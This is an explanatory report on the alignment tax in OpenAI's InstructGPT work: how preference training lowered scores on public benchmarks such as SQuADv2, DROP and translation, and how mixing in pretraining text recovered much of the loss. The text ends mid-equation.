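# The Alignment Tax on Public Language Benchmarks, from InstructGPT Onward

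## What the alignment tax is and how preference training works

An alignment tax is the capability that an AI system loses when its developers train it to behave as people want. The best-known measurement came from the AI company OpenAI, whose researchers trained GPT-3, a large language model, on human judgments of its answers. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original. But Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that the training lowered the model's scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. A change to the training recovered much of the loss. Researchers have since disagreed about how large the tax is and whether it is a loss at all.

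GPT-3 is a base model, which means it has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The largest version, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. About three-fifths of that text came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest from linked web pages, books and English Wikipedia. Nothing in this training rewards a model for doing what a user asks. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more writing assignments. That is a reasonable prediction, since writing exercises on the web often come in lists.

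### From base model to InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgments, and trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters in three steps.

**Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote the answers they thought the model should give to about 13,000 prompts. They had also written most of the prompts; the rest came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to predict the next token in these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

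**A reward model.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. From these pairs a separate model with 6 billion parameters learned to give any answer a single number, its reward. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises

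$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Equal rewards amount to predicting a coin toss. A lead of 1 predicts that a contractor will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model was learning from a noisy target.

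**Reinforcement learning.** The program draws one of about 31,000 customer prompts, the language model writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers. The full run had 256,000 rounds, or roughly eight per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues call the resulting models "PPO", and call a variant "PPO-ptx" if it also keeps training on the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on. They usually use "InstructGPT" to mean the PPO-ptx variant.

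The reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences, so a language model trained hard enough to maximize its scores can drift towards answers that score well but that no contractor would like. The KL penalty is meant to limit this drift. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each token of an answer, the program compares the probability that the model in training gives it with the probability that the SFT model gives it, and lowers the reward in proportion to the logarithm of their ratio. The penalty is tiny for an answer that the SFT model might easily have written, but an answer that it would hardly ever have written is penalized heavily and needs a much higher score from the reward model to make up for it. The strength of the penalty needs tuning. Contractors rated the models poorly both when OpenAI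 removed the penalty and when OpenAI set it to a hundred times its usual value.

The penalty keeps the model close to the SFT model rather than to GPT-3, so it does not by itself restore any capability that SFT has already damaged.

### Tests and scores

The public tests are fixed sets of questions with known answers, so a program can mark them. DROP and SQuADv2 contain questions about a passage of text, and DROP's often require counting or comparing. HellaSwag gives a short description and several continuations, only one of which makes sense. In RTE, the model has to judge whether a passage supports a conclusion. For translation, OpenAI used French sentences from the 2015 WMT machine translation contest.

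In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains an instruction and the question. In few-shot testing, worked examples come before the question. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, while Ouyang and colleagues used 15 on HellaSwag, RTE and translation, and four extra passages with their questions on DROP. Neither method changes the model's parameters. The examples explain the task and also show the expected form of an answer, which helps a base model that has never learned to follow instructions.

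Three kinds of score do most of the work. The first, F1, measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the target answer. It combines precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the target) with recall (the share of the target's words that occur in the answer):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

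One DROP passage lists a city's population by age, and the question is which age group had the second most people. The target is "25 to 44". If a model answers "People aged 25 to 44", three of its five words are in the target, so precision is 0.6. All three target words are in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is then 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75. The answer is correct but loses a quarter of the credit because of its two extra words.

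BLEU is a similar measure for translation. It counts the sequences of one to four words that a translation shares with a human reference, and penalizes translations that are too short. Scores range from 0 to 100, and a good translation can score badly if its wording differs from the reference.

To measure multiple-choice accuracy, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable option as the model's choice, so the model need not write anything. The probability is usually averaged over the option's tokens so that long options aren't penalized. Guessing would score 25% on HellaSwag, which has four options, and 50% on RTE, which has two.

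### The sign of the tax

With a score in hand, the tax is a subtraction:

$$\text{tax} = \text{baseline's score} - \text{trained model's score}$$

A positive result means that training lowered the score, and a negative result, called a negative alignment tax, means that training raised it. The result depends on which scores are compared. All the scores below come from Ouyang and colleagues, and the trained model in every row is PPO without the extra pretraining text.

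| Test | Size | Prompt | Baseline | Baseline score | PPO score | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 175B | few-shot | GPT-3 | 69.8 | 52.0 | +17.8 |
| RTE (accuracy, %) | 175B | few-shot | GPT-3 | 61.4 | 71.1 | −9.7 |
| RTE (accuracy, %) | 6B | few-shot | GPT-3 | 68.2 | 58.5 | +9.7 |
| RTE (accuracy, %) | 6B | zero-shot | GPT-3 | 61.7 | 70.8 | −9.1 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 175B | few-shot | GPT-3 | 79.1 | 75.9 | +3.2 |
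| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 175B | few-shot | SFT | 74.1 | 75.9 | −1.8 |

The same 175-billion-parameter model shows a large alignment tax on SQuADv2 and a gain of almost ten points on RTE. At 6 billion parameters, RTE shows either a tax or a gain of about nine points, depending on whether the prompt contains worked examples. RTE has only 277 questions, so each score has a standard error of about three points, and nine-point differences are probably real, but not certainly. HellaSwag has more than 10,000 questions, so its differences, though smaller, are unlikely to be due to chance.

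The HellaSwag rows differ only in the baseline. After the whole procedure, the model scores 3.2 points lower than GPT-3 but 1.8 points higher than the SFT model, so PPO appears to recover some of the points lost in training on demonstrations. However, PPO did not start from the SFT model used in this comparison. That model went through the demonstrations 16 times, while PPO's starting model went through them twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. This difference in training could account for some or all of the 1.8 points.

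So "the alignment tax of InstructGPT" is not a single number. A claim about it needs a test, a prompt and a baseline attached.

### Where the phrase comes from

The idea of an alignment tax began as a claim about development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, now on the Alignment Forum, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One built an aligned advanced AI with care, and the other cut every possible corner. He argued, without using the word "tax", that the careful project would normally take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less.

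The earliest use of "alignment tax" in Wiktionary's entry for the phrase is from an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, who published the text in 2020 as *Current work in AI alignment*. Christiano credited Yudkowsky with the idea and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". By then the term covered a gap in competence as well as a delay. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* also uses the term broadly, for a cost in developers' time, computing power or performance.

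A little later, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic applied the idea to benchmark scores. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* compared scores with and without a long prompt of example conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They headed the comparison "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" because the prompt could lower or raise scores. Three months later, the InstructGPT paper used the term "alignment tax" for the effects of preference training.

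Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project, later divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax. The development tax is what a company spends on researchers, contractors and computing for alignment. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Computing was a small part of that. According to figures from Ouyang and colleagues, the final SFT and PPO-ptx runs at the largest model size used less than 2% of the computation that went into GPT-3. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a base model and having an aligned one, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to about three by the time Leike wrote.

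In the rest of this report, "alignment tax" means the performance tax, which is the subject of the dispute over public benchmarks. Leike defines the tax separately for each capability: if the unaligned model performs at level Z and the aligned model performs below Z, there is a tax on that capability. Leike prefers to measure the loss as the extra computation the aligned model needs to reach Z. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one to reach Z, the tax is 100%. This measure has the advantage of converting directly into money, but the InstructGPT results are differences in score.

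### Why a tax would matter

OpenAI's researchers worried about the tax mainly because it could discourage the adoption of alignment techniques. A company choosing between an aligned model and a more capable unaligned one has a reason to pick the second, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". They were thinking of future, highly capable systems as much as of GPT-3.

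Leike describes how an alignment tax could lose a company customers. Suppose several companies have equally good base models, and one of them aligns its model in a way that reduces capability X. Customers who need X can move to a competitor, which is easy when they use the models through an API. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in such a market. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. Leike concedes that this is only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways too. The argument is also weaker where companies aren't competing for customers. For AI systems that do alignment research, Leike thought a tenfold or even a hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable.

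The adoption argument holds only if customers care about the capability on which the score fell, which is doubtful for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering, the sort of task that public benchmarks mostly cover, made up about 18% of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Leike added that the aligned models were easier to work with for most uses. A drop on SQuADv2 could still drive away a customer whose product answers questions about documents, but it is weak evidence that the model became less useful to the larger group who wanted help with writing.

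## The losses InstructGPT measured

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3, the SFT model and the PPO model at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. When the researchers introduce the alignment tax they name four tests, and at the largest size PPO scored below GPT-3 on all four, with or without worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | PPO, few-shot | Tax | GPT-3, zero-shot | PPO, zero-shot | Tax |
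|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 17.80 | 64.30 | 43.68 | 20.62 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 7.49 | 27.53 | 13.08 | 14.45 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 13.35 | 38.92 | 24.16 | 14.76 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 3.2 | 78.1 | 74.3 | 3.8 |

The first three losses are large. On zero-shot DROP, PPO scored less than half as high as GPT-3. On SQuADv2 and translation, the 175-billion-parameter PPO model scored below even the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, which got 58.9 on SQuADv2 and 31.4 on translation few-shot, and 52.0 and 30.7 zero-shot. So on those two tests, the training lowered scores more than replacing GPT-3 with a version less than a hundredth of its size would have. Yet contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3.

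The drops in reading comprehension are too large to be explained by chance. Both reading tests have roughly 10,000 questions, so the standard error of each score is about half a point. The GPT-3 baseline that OpenAI compared with PPO was not unusually strong either, since its few-shot scores nearly match those Brown and colleagues published two years earlier (69.8 on SQuADv2, 36.5 on DROP and 79.3% on HellaSwag). The zero-shot scores agree less closely, so the zero-shot losses probably depend more on details of the test setup.

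### What the tests ask

SQuADv2 tests whether a model can tell when a paragraph doesn't answer a question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to an existing set of answerable ones. Crowdworkers wrote the new questions so that each paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is the tempting wrong answer. The model should decline to answer such questions, and OpenAI's prompt told it to do so by writing "Not in background."

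Of the 11,873 questions OpenAI used, 5,945 are unanswerable. Under Rajpurkar and colleagues' scoring rule, declining to answer one of these earns full marks and any other response earns nothing. A program that declined every question would therefore score about 50. PPO's zero-shot score of 43.7 is below that, and its few-shot score of 52.0 is barely above it.

If OpenAI followed the same rule, a model that never declined could score at most 49.9. GPT-3 scored 64.3 zero-shot, so it would have had to correctly decline at least 29% of the unanswerable questions. PPO's 43.7 could come from a model that never declined but did very well on the answerable questions, with an F1 of about 87, or from one that declined fairly often and did badly on them. Ouyang and colleagues give only the overall score, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from declining too rarely. It would be a bit surprising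 if PPO guessed more often than GPT-3, since contractors found that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 when answering customers' questions about a supplied text.

DROP requires some calculation as well as reading. For *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected Wikipedia passages full of numbers, many of them summaries of American football games, and paid crowdworkers to write questions about them. The workers could submit only questions that an existing reading system got wrong. One question asks how many dollars above its high estimate of \$12 million a painting sold for, when the passage gives the price as \$16.3 million. Other questions ask which kicker scored the most field goals, or where a king traveled first. About two-thirds of the answers are numbers. Experts score 96.4 on F1, and GPT-3 was already weak at this task before OpenAI trained it further.

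The translation test has 1,500 French sentences. A fall of 13 or 14 BLEU points is large, though some of it could come from freer wording that a bilingual reader would accept. Ouyang and colleagues don't report human ratings of these translations.

HellaSwag has the smallest loss of the four and is the only one in which the model doesn't write anything. One item describes people water-skiing on a river and offers four possible endings, such as more people taking off their clothing and doing half jumps in the water. Brown and colleagues report that people get 95.6% of HellaSwag items right. Longer or differently worded answers can't lower a HellaSwag score, and the drop is too big to be chance, so at least a small part of the tax doesn't come from how the model phrases its answers.

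Scores also fell on two tests outside the headline four. QuAC is a set of conversations about a paragraph, in which each question may depend on earlier ones. The largest model's F1 fell from 45.4 to 36.0 few-shot and from 42.6 to 34.5 zero-shot. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, the model has to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, as in "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry." Few-shot accuracy fell from 79.8% to 65.4%, and zero-shot accuracy from 74.0% to 68.3%. That test has only 104 questions. The few-shot drop of about 15 questions is probably real, but the zero-shot drop of six could easily be chance.

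### Scores that rose

The same training raised other scores. In one RTE question, the model must judge whether a passage describing magnetic levitation trains as technically ready for commercial use implies that they are in commercial use. The largest model's zero-shot accuracy on RTE rose from 56.3% to 70.4%, a gain of about 39 of the 277 questions, which is too many to be luck. But GPT-3 had a lot of room to improve, since guessing gets 50%. Brown and colleagues had also found GPT-3 close to chance on this task at most sizes.

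The results on sentiment are more revealing. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank asks whether a short snippet of text is positive or negative, and guessing again gets 50%:

| Size | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | zero-shot | 59.2% | 81.7% |
| 1.3B | few-shot | 84.2% | 79.4% |
| 6B | zero-shot | 61.6% | 82.0% |
| 6B | few-shot | 93.0% | 88.0% |
| 175B | zero-shot | 89.8% | 92.0% |
| 175B | few-shot | 94.4% | 94.4% |

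At the two smaller sizes, zero-shot accuracy rose by more than 20 points. But 15 worked examples brought the small GPT-3 models to 84% and 93% without further training, and with those examples the PPO models scored about five points lower than GPT-3. The training seems to have taught the small models what the task was, which the examples could also do, while slightly reducing their accuracy when the task was already clear. For the largest model, the zero-shot gain was only 2.2 points on 872 questions, which could be noise.

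For the largest model, the four headline losses are all larger in zero-shot than in few-shot testing, although Ouyang and colleagues say the regressions are most marked in few-shot testing. Their remark better fits the smaller models' sentiment scores, which show a loss only when the prompt contains examples.

News summarization also improved, though a mistake in the published numbers makes it hard to say by how much. The largest model's score rose from 0.196 to 0.227 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary and a human reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. However, the results table gives identical scores for summaries of news articles and summaries of Reddit posts across all twelve models. Two different sets of texts would hardly ever produce such a match, so one row is almost certainly a copy of the other, and it isn't clear which set the scores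 belong to. The description of the few-shot examples for both sets also mistakenly lists 15 French and English sentence pairs from the translation test.

The biggest gain is on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. With the standard prompt and automatic scoring, the largest model's share of true and informative answers rose from 25% to 75%. But Ouyang and colleagues credit Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the researchers behind TruthfulQA, with pointing out that the automatic metrics exaggerated PPO's gains. Human raters still found an improvement, but the InstructGPT researchers describe it as small.

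After the training, the largest model's big losses were on tests that require a short, exact answer or a close match to a reference translation. On the multiple-choice tests, its HellaSwag score fell a little, its RTE score rose and its sentiment score hardly changed. Its scores also rose on summarization and TruthfulQA, where the answers are free text too, so having to write an answer doesn't by itself explain the losses. The rules for scoring written answers are an obvious possible cause.

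OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company's announcement of the models, explains the tax differently, saying that aligning the models only on customers' tasks worsened their performance on other academic tasks. This explanation fits translation reasonably well, since more than 96% of the training data was English. It fits the other results less well, since scores fell on questions about a supplied text, which were 2.6% of customers' prompts, but rose on summarization, which was only 4.2%.

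### Losses by model size

On most of the tests where scores fell, the largest model lost the most. The zero-shot tax on SQuADv2 was 6.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 11.2 at 6 billion and 20.6 at 175 billion. On DROP it was 3.0, 7.6 and 14.5. The tax on translation dipped from 10.8 to 9.8 before rising to 14.8, and the tax on HellaSwag showed no trend. With worked examples in the prompt, the 6-billion-parameter model lost slightly less than the smallest one on all four tests, but the largest still lost the most.

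Larger models had more to lose because they started with higher scores, but those higher scores don't fully explain their losses. On zero-shot DROP, the smallest model lost 17% of its score, the middle one 38% and the largest 52%. On zero-shot SQuADv2, PPO removed the benefit of size. GPT-3's score rose from 52.0 to 58.7 to 64.3 as the model grew, while the PPO models scored 45.4, 47.4 and 43.7, from smallest to largest.

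These results are weak evidence for a general rule because they cover only three model sizes, and OpenAI changed some settings along with the size. During the supervised fine-tuning before PPO, the largest model trained on 8 examples at a time and the others on 32. All three also learned from the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, so the largest was about 29 times the size of its reward model. The researchers used a single reward model to make the sizes easier to compare, but they didn't test whether the mismatch affected the benchmark results.

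Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with different scores. Ouyang and colleagues mention repeating reinforcement learning with three seeds only for a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model. If the single 175-billion-parameter PPO run was unlucky, its scores on several tests could be low together, so the agreement between tests is weaker evidence about size than it looks.

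### Which stage did the damage

Since OpenAI also tested the SFT models, it is tempting to split each loss into a part from supervised fine-tuning and a part from reinforcement learning. For the largest model, the scores changed as follows:

| Test | Prompt | From GPT-3 to SFT | From SFT to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | few-shot | −3.85 | −13.95 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | zero-shot | −6.63 | −13.99 |
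| DROP (F1) | few-shot | +0.58 | −8.07 |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | −11.74 | −2.71 |
| QuAC (F1) | few-shot | +3.39 | −12.77 |
| QuAC (F1) | zero-shot | +2.67 | −10.70 |
| French to English (BLEU) | few-shot | −4.86 | −8.49 |
| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | −2.02 | −12.74 |

On SQuADv2, QuAC and translation, most or all of the loss appears between SFT and PPO. On zero-shot DROP, about four-fifths of the loss had already appeared in the SFT model, with the score falling from 27.5 to 15.8. With worked examples, the same SFT model scores 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's few-shot score, so it could evidently still do the reading and arithmetic. The examples supplied something it lacked in the zero-shot test, perhaps the expected form of an answer.

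The split also changes with model size. On zero-shot SQuADv2, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 52.0, the SFT model of that size scored 36.9, and the PPO model scored 45.4. Read as a sequence, these scores would mean that supervised fine-tuning caused the entire drop and reinforcement learning then recovered about half of it.

The published table scores an SFT model trained for sixteen passes through the demonstrations, but PPO started from one trained for two passes, which the table omits. The scores therefore don't follow one model through successive stages of training. The sixteen-pass model had probably drifted further from GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models began to overfit after a single pass, getting worse at predicting demonstrations they hadn't trained on, but they continued training because contractors preferred the results. If PPO's starting point was closer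 to GPT-3, the table makes supervised fine-tuning look more harmful, and reinforcement learning less harmful, than they were in the models OpenAI went on to train with PPO.

A longer training run supports this reading. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model with reinforcement learning for twice the usual number of rounds and tracked its scores. The model started the run better than GPT-3 on both DROP and SQuADv2 and ended it slightly worse on both. Since both variants of PPO start from the same kind of model, the lighter supervised fine-tuning apparently did not lower these two scores at that size, and the decline came during reinforcement learning. Nobody has published the same curve for the 175-billion-parameter model, where the losses were largest. Still, reinforcement learning is the more likely source of most of the tax in the PPO models, while the heavier sixteen-pass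 fine-tuning also lowered the SFT models' scores.

OpenAI built the reward model from a copy of GPT-3 already fine-tuned on several public datasets, including DROP and QuAC, but this made no obvious difference. The language model learned only from the reward model's scores for its responses to customers' prompts, and its results on DROP and QuAC still fell. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they built the reward model from ordinary GPT-3 or from an SFT model.

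### Tests by outside researchers

A study from outside OpenAI also found losses, but at a different stage. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested six OpenAI models on 21 datasets. Three of the models form a rough before-and-after series. The base model, code-davinci-002, had trained on ordinary text and code. OpenAI fine-tuned it without reinforcement learning to make text-davinci-002, using human demonstrations and model answers that raters had given full marks. OpenAI then used PPO to make text-davinci-003.

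Most of the losses came in the first step, from the base model to text-davinci-002. Ye and colleagues found text-davinci-002 better than its base model at resolving pronouns and at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. On other tasks it was about equal or worse, especially when the prompt included examples. In a test of judging whether a laptop review is positive or negative about a particular feature, with three examples in the prompt, the base model got 97% right, text-davinci-002 got 85% and text-davinci-003 got 86%. Most other scores also changed little with the move to PPO, but they fell on two kinds of task. The base model answered only 100 questions per dataset, so small differences mean little, but a 12-point gap is hard to dismiss.

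These results show that fine-tuning on chosen answers can lower benchmark scores without any reinforcement learning. They don't overturn the evidence from the longer run, because the models and training data differ. According to OpenAI, even the InstructGPT models it offered to customers in January 2022 were trained with a "slightly different training method" from the paper's, so outsiders who tested them were not testing the models in the tables above.

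No one outside OpenAI has ever been able to repeat the original experiment exactly. Ouyang and colleagues state in the conference version's checklist that they did not include the code and data needed to reproduce their main results. They did release their models' answers on the public tests, so other researchers can rescore them under different rules.

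## Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning

OpenAI's remedy for the losses was PPO-ptx, the variant of PPO that keeps training on pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues trained it to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

In the first bracket, $x$ is a customer's prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The rest of that bracket is the KL penalty, where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is PPO's starting model, and $\beta$ is the penalty's strength, set to 0.02. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over customers' prompts and the model's answers.

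The last term is new. In it, $z$ is a randomly chosen piece of text from GPT-3's training data, and $\log\pi(z)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn. The sum rises when the model predicts the text better, and it doesn't depend on any prompt, answer or reward. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives plain PPO, and OpenAI set it to 27.8 for PPO-ptx. Rewards and log-probabilities are in different units, so this value doesn't mean that the pretraining text is 27.8 times as important as the reward. A reward model with a wider spread of scores would need a different $\gamma$ for the same balance.

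### One update

The program draws 512 customer prompts, and the model writes an answer to each. The program splits the answers into eight minibatches of 64 and makes one update per minibatch. For each update, it computes the PPO gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that would raise reward minus penalty fastest on those 64 answers. It also computes the gradient that would make a set of pretraining texts more probable, multiplies it by 27.8, and adds it to the PPO gradient. It then uses the sum to change the parameters. If better answers and better prediction of web text require opposite changes to a parameter, the larger term in the sum determines which way the parameter moves.

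OpenAI used eight pretraining texts for every answer, or 512 texts per update. The full run of 256,000 answers took 4,000 updates and used about 2 million texts. If every text filled the model's window of roughly 2,000 tokens, that would be about 4 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the number GPT-3 was originally trained on.

The ratio of eight was a compromise. More texts per update make the estimate of the pretraining gradient less noisy, even with $\gamma$ unchanged. At a ratio of four, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on, despite the added term. A ratio of 32 gave better human ratings in preliminary experiments but made training several times slower. A ratio of eight doubled the training time compared with plain PPO.

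### How much of the loss came back

The share of the loss that the mix recovered is

$$\frac{\text{PPO-ptx score}-\text{PPO score}}{\text{GPT-3 score}-\text{PPO score}}$$

A result of 100% means that PPO-ptx drew level with GPT-3. For the 175-billion-parameter models, the four headline tests come out as follows:

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
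| DROP (F1) | few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| French to English (BLEU) | few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 191% |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 168% |

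Mixing in pretraining text works well when the prompt includes worked examples. It removes the SQuADv2 loss of almost 18 points and about three-quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, the model scores nearly three points above GPT-3, a gap too large to be chance on 10,000 questions. The reason isn't obvious, since GPT-3 had already trained on far more of the same text, which makes the extra text alone an unlikely cause.

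Zero-shot DROP is the exception. PPO-ptx is still 12.3 points below GPT-3, having lost 45% of GPT-3's score, which is hard to square with the "minimal performance regressions" in the paper's abstract. The smaller models do worse still:

| Test | Prompt | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 95% | 115% | 101% |
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 1% | −2% | 78% |
| DROP | few-shot | 60% | 77% | 74% |
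| DROP | zero-shot | 0% | −22% | 15% |
| French to English | few-shot | 62% | 65% | 76% |
| French to English | zero-shot | 55% | 53% | 69% |

A negative share means that the score was lower with the mix than with PPO alone. At 6 billion parameters, PPO cut the zero-shot DROP score from 19.96 to 12.34, and PPO-ptx scored 10.64. At the two smaller sizes, the mix had almost no effect on zero-shot SQuADv2 scores, although it recovered almost all of the models' few-shot loss.

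Ouyang and colleagues write that the mix "mitigates these performance regressions on all datasets". This is correct for the few-shot results they cite, in which PPO-ptx scored higher than PPO for every combination of test and model size where PPO scored below GPT-3. It isn't correct for zero-shot testing. They also write that PPO-ptx still lags behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation, but the largest model lags on SQuADv2 only in zero-shot testing.

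Two tests of social bias may help explain why pretraining text repairs one kind of score and not the other. Winogender and CrowS-Pairs contain pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as "he" or "she". The score is the entropy, in bits, of how the model divides its probability between the two sentences, where 1 means no preference. With no instruction before the sentences, the largest GPT-3 averages 0.735 on Winogender, PPO 0.618 and PPO-ptx 0.737. On CrowS-Pairs the figures are 0.410, 0.326 and 0.413. PPO-ptx scores almost the same as GPT-3 on both tests, and the scores are nearly as close at the smaller sizes.

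That changes when an instruction to be polite and unbiased comes first. On CrowS-Pairs, GPT-3 then averages 0.362, PPO 0.270 and PPO-ptx 0.243, so the mix moves the model slightly further from GPT-3. On Winogender it closes only part of the gap. The mix seems to restore GPT-3's behavior on text that looks like a web page, and to do much less when the prompt looks like a request. A prompt with 15 solved examples has a repeating pattern, as many web pages do, and the pretraining term rewards continuing a pattern. A bare instruction is closer to a customer's prompt, where the reward model has the most influence. This explanation is only a guess, but it fits another odd result, which is that none of the nine fine-tuned models, whether SFT, PPO or PPO-ptx, scores above 16 on zero-shot DROP.

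### Tuning the mix

OpenAI chose $\gamma$ by training the 1.3-billion-parameter model with a range of values and measuring its SQuADv2 and DROP scores and its reward on held-out prompts. Values of 20 or more restored both scores. Larger values lowered the reward, but 27.8 lowered it only slightly and worked at all three model sizes. The contractors' ratings hardly depended on the exact value. The restored SQuADv2 scores were presumably few-shot, since the final PPO-ptx model of that size scores 6.5 points below GPT-3 zero-shot.

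OpenAI reports the recovery partly on the same tests it used to choose $\gamma$, which is a weakness. The bias is probably small, because OpenAI tuned $\gamma$ on the smallest model, and the largest model recovered about as well on tests not used for tuning. It regained 76% of its few-shot loss on translation, and its few-shot score on QuAC, a conversational reading test, rose from 36.0 to 47.0, just above GPT-3's 45.4.

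The repair may not last as training continues. In the double-length run of 512,000 rounds, the 1.3-billion-parameter model slipped below GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2, even though the pretraining term was active throughout. At this strength, then, the mix slows the loss without stopping it, and the remaining tax depends partly on when training ends. OpenAI lost nothing by stopping at 256,000 rounds, because training that model for longer brought no benefit.

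The comparison between PPO and PPO-ptx is also imperfect. Their shared starting model had already seen some pretraining text during supervised fine-tuning, so the recovery figures measure only what the mix added during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also searched for a good learning rate with and without the mix and kept the models that contractors rated highest, so the two final models may have used different learning rates. In that search, the mix seemed to make the choice of learning rate matter less. Without it, every run at the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter sizes with a learning rate above about 0.000008 diverged, meaning that training broke down.

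### Why a stronger KL penalty did less

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty could preserve the scores without pretraining text. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they switched off the pretraining term and raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. They also measured drift from GPT-3 instead of from the fine-tuned starting model, which should have given the penalty its best chance. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply.

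The penalty is an average over only customers' prompts and the model's answers to them. The same parameters that produce a slogan for a customer also produce translations from French, so an update that improves the slogans can make the translations worse. If the batch contains no French, the penalty doesn't change. The pretraining term does include such text, at least occasionally. If the model becomes worse at predicting it, $\log\pi(z)$ falls and the next gradient acts to raise it again.

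A second difference is less obvious. The pretraining term is itself a KL divergence in disguise, by an identity that Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, use to treat all stages of training alike. If $p$ is the distribution of pretraining text, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}[\log p(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}[\log\pi(z)]$$

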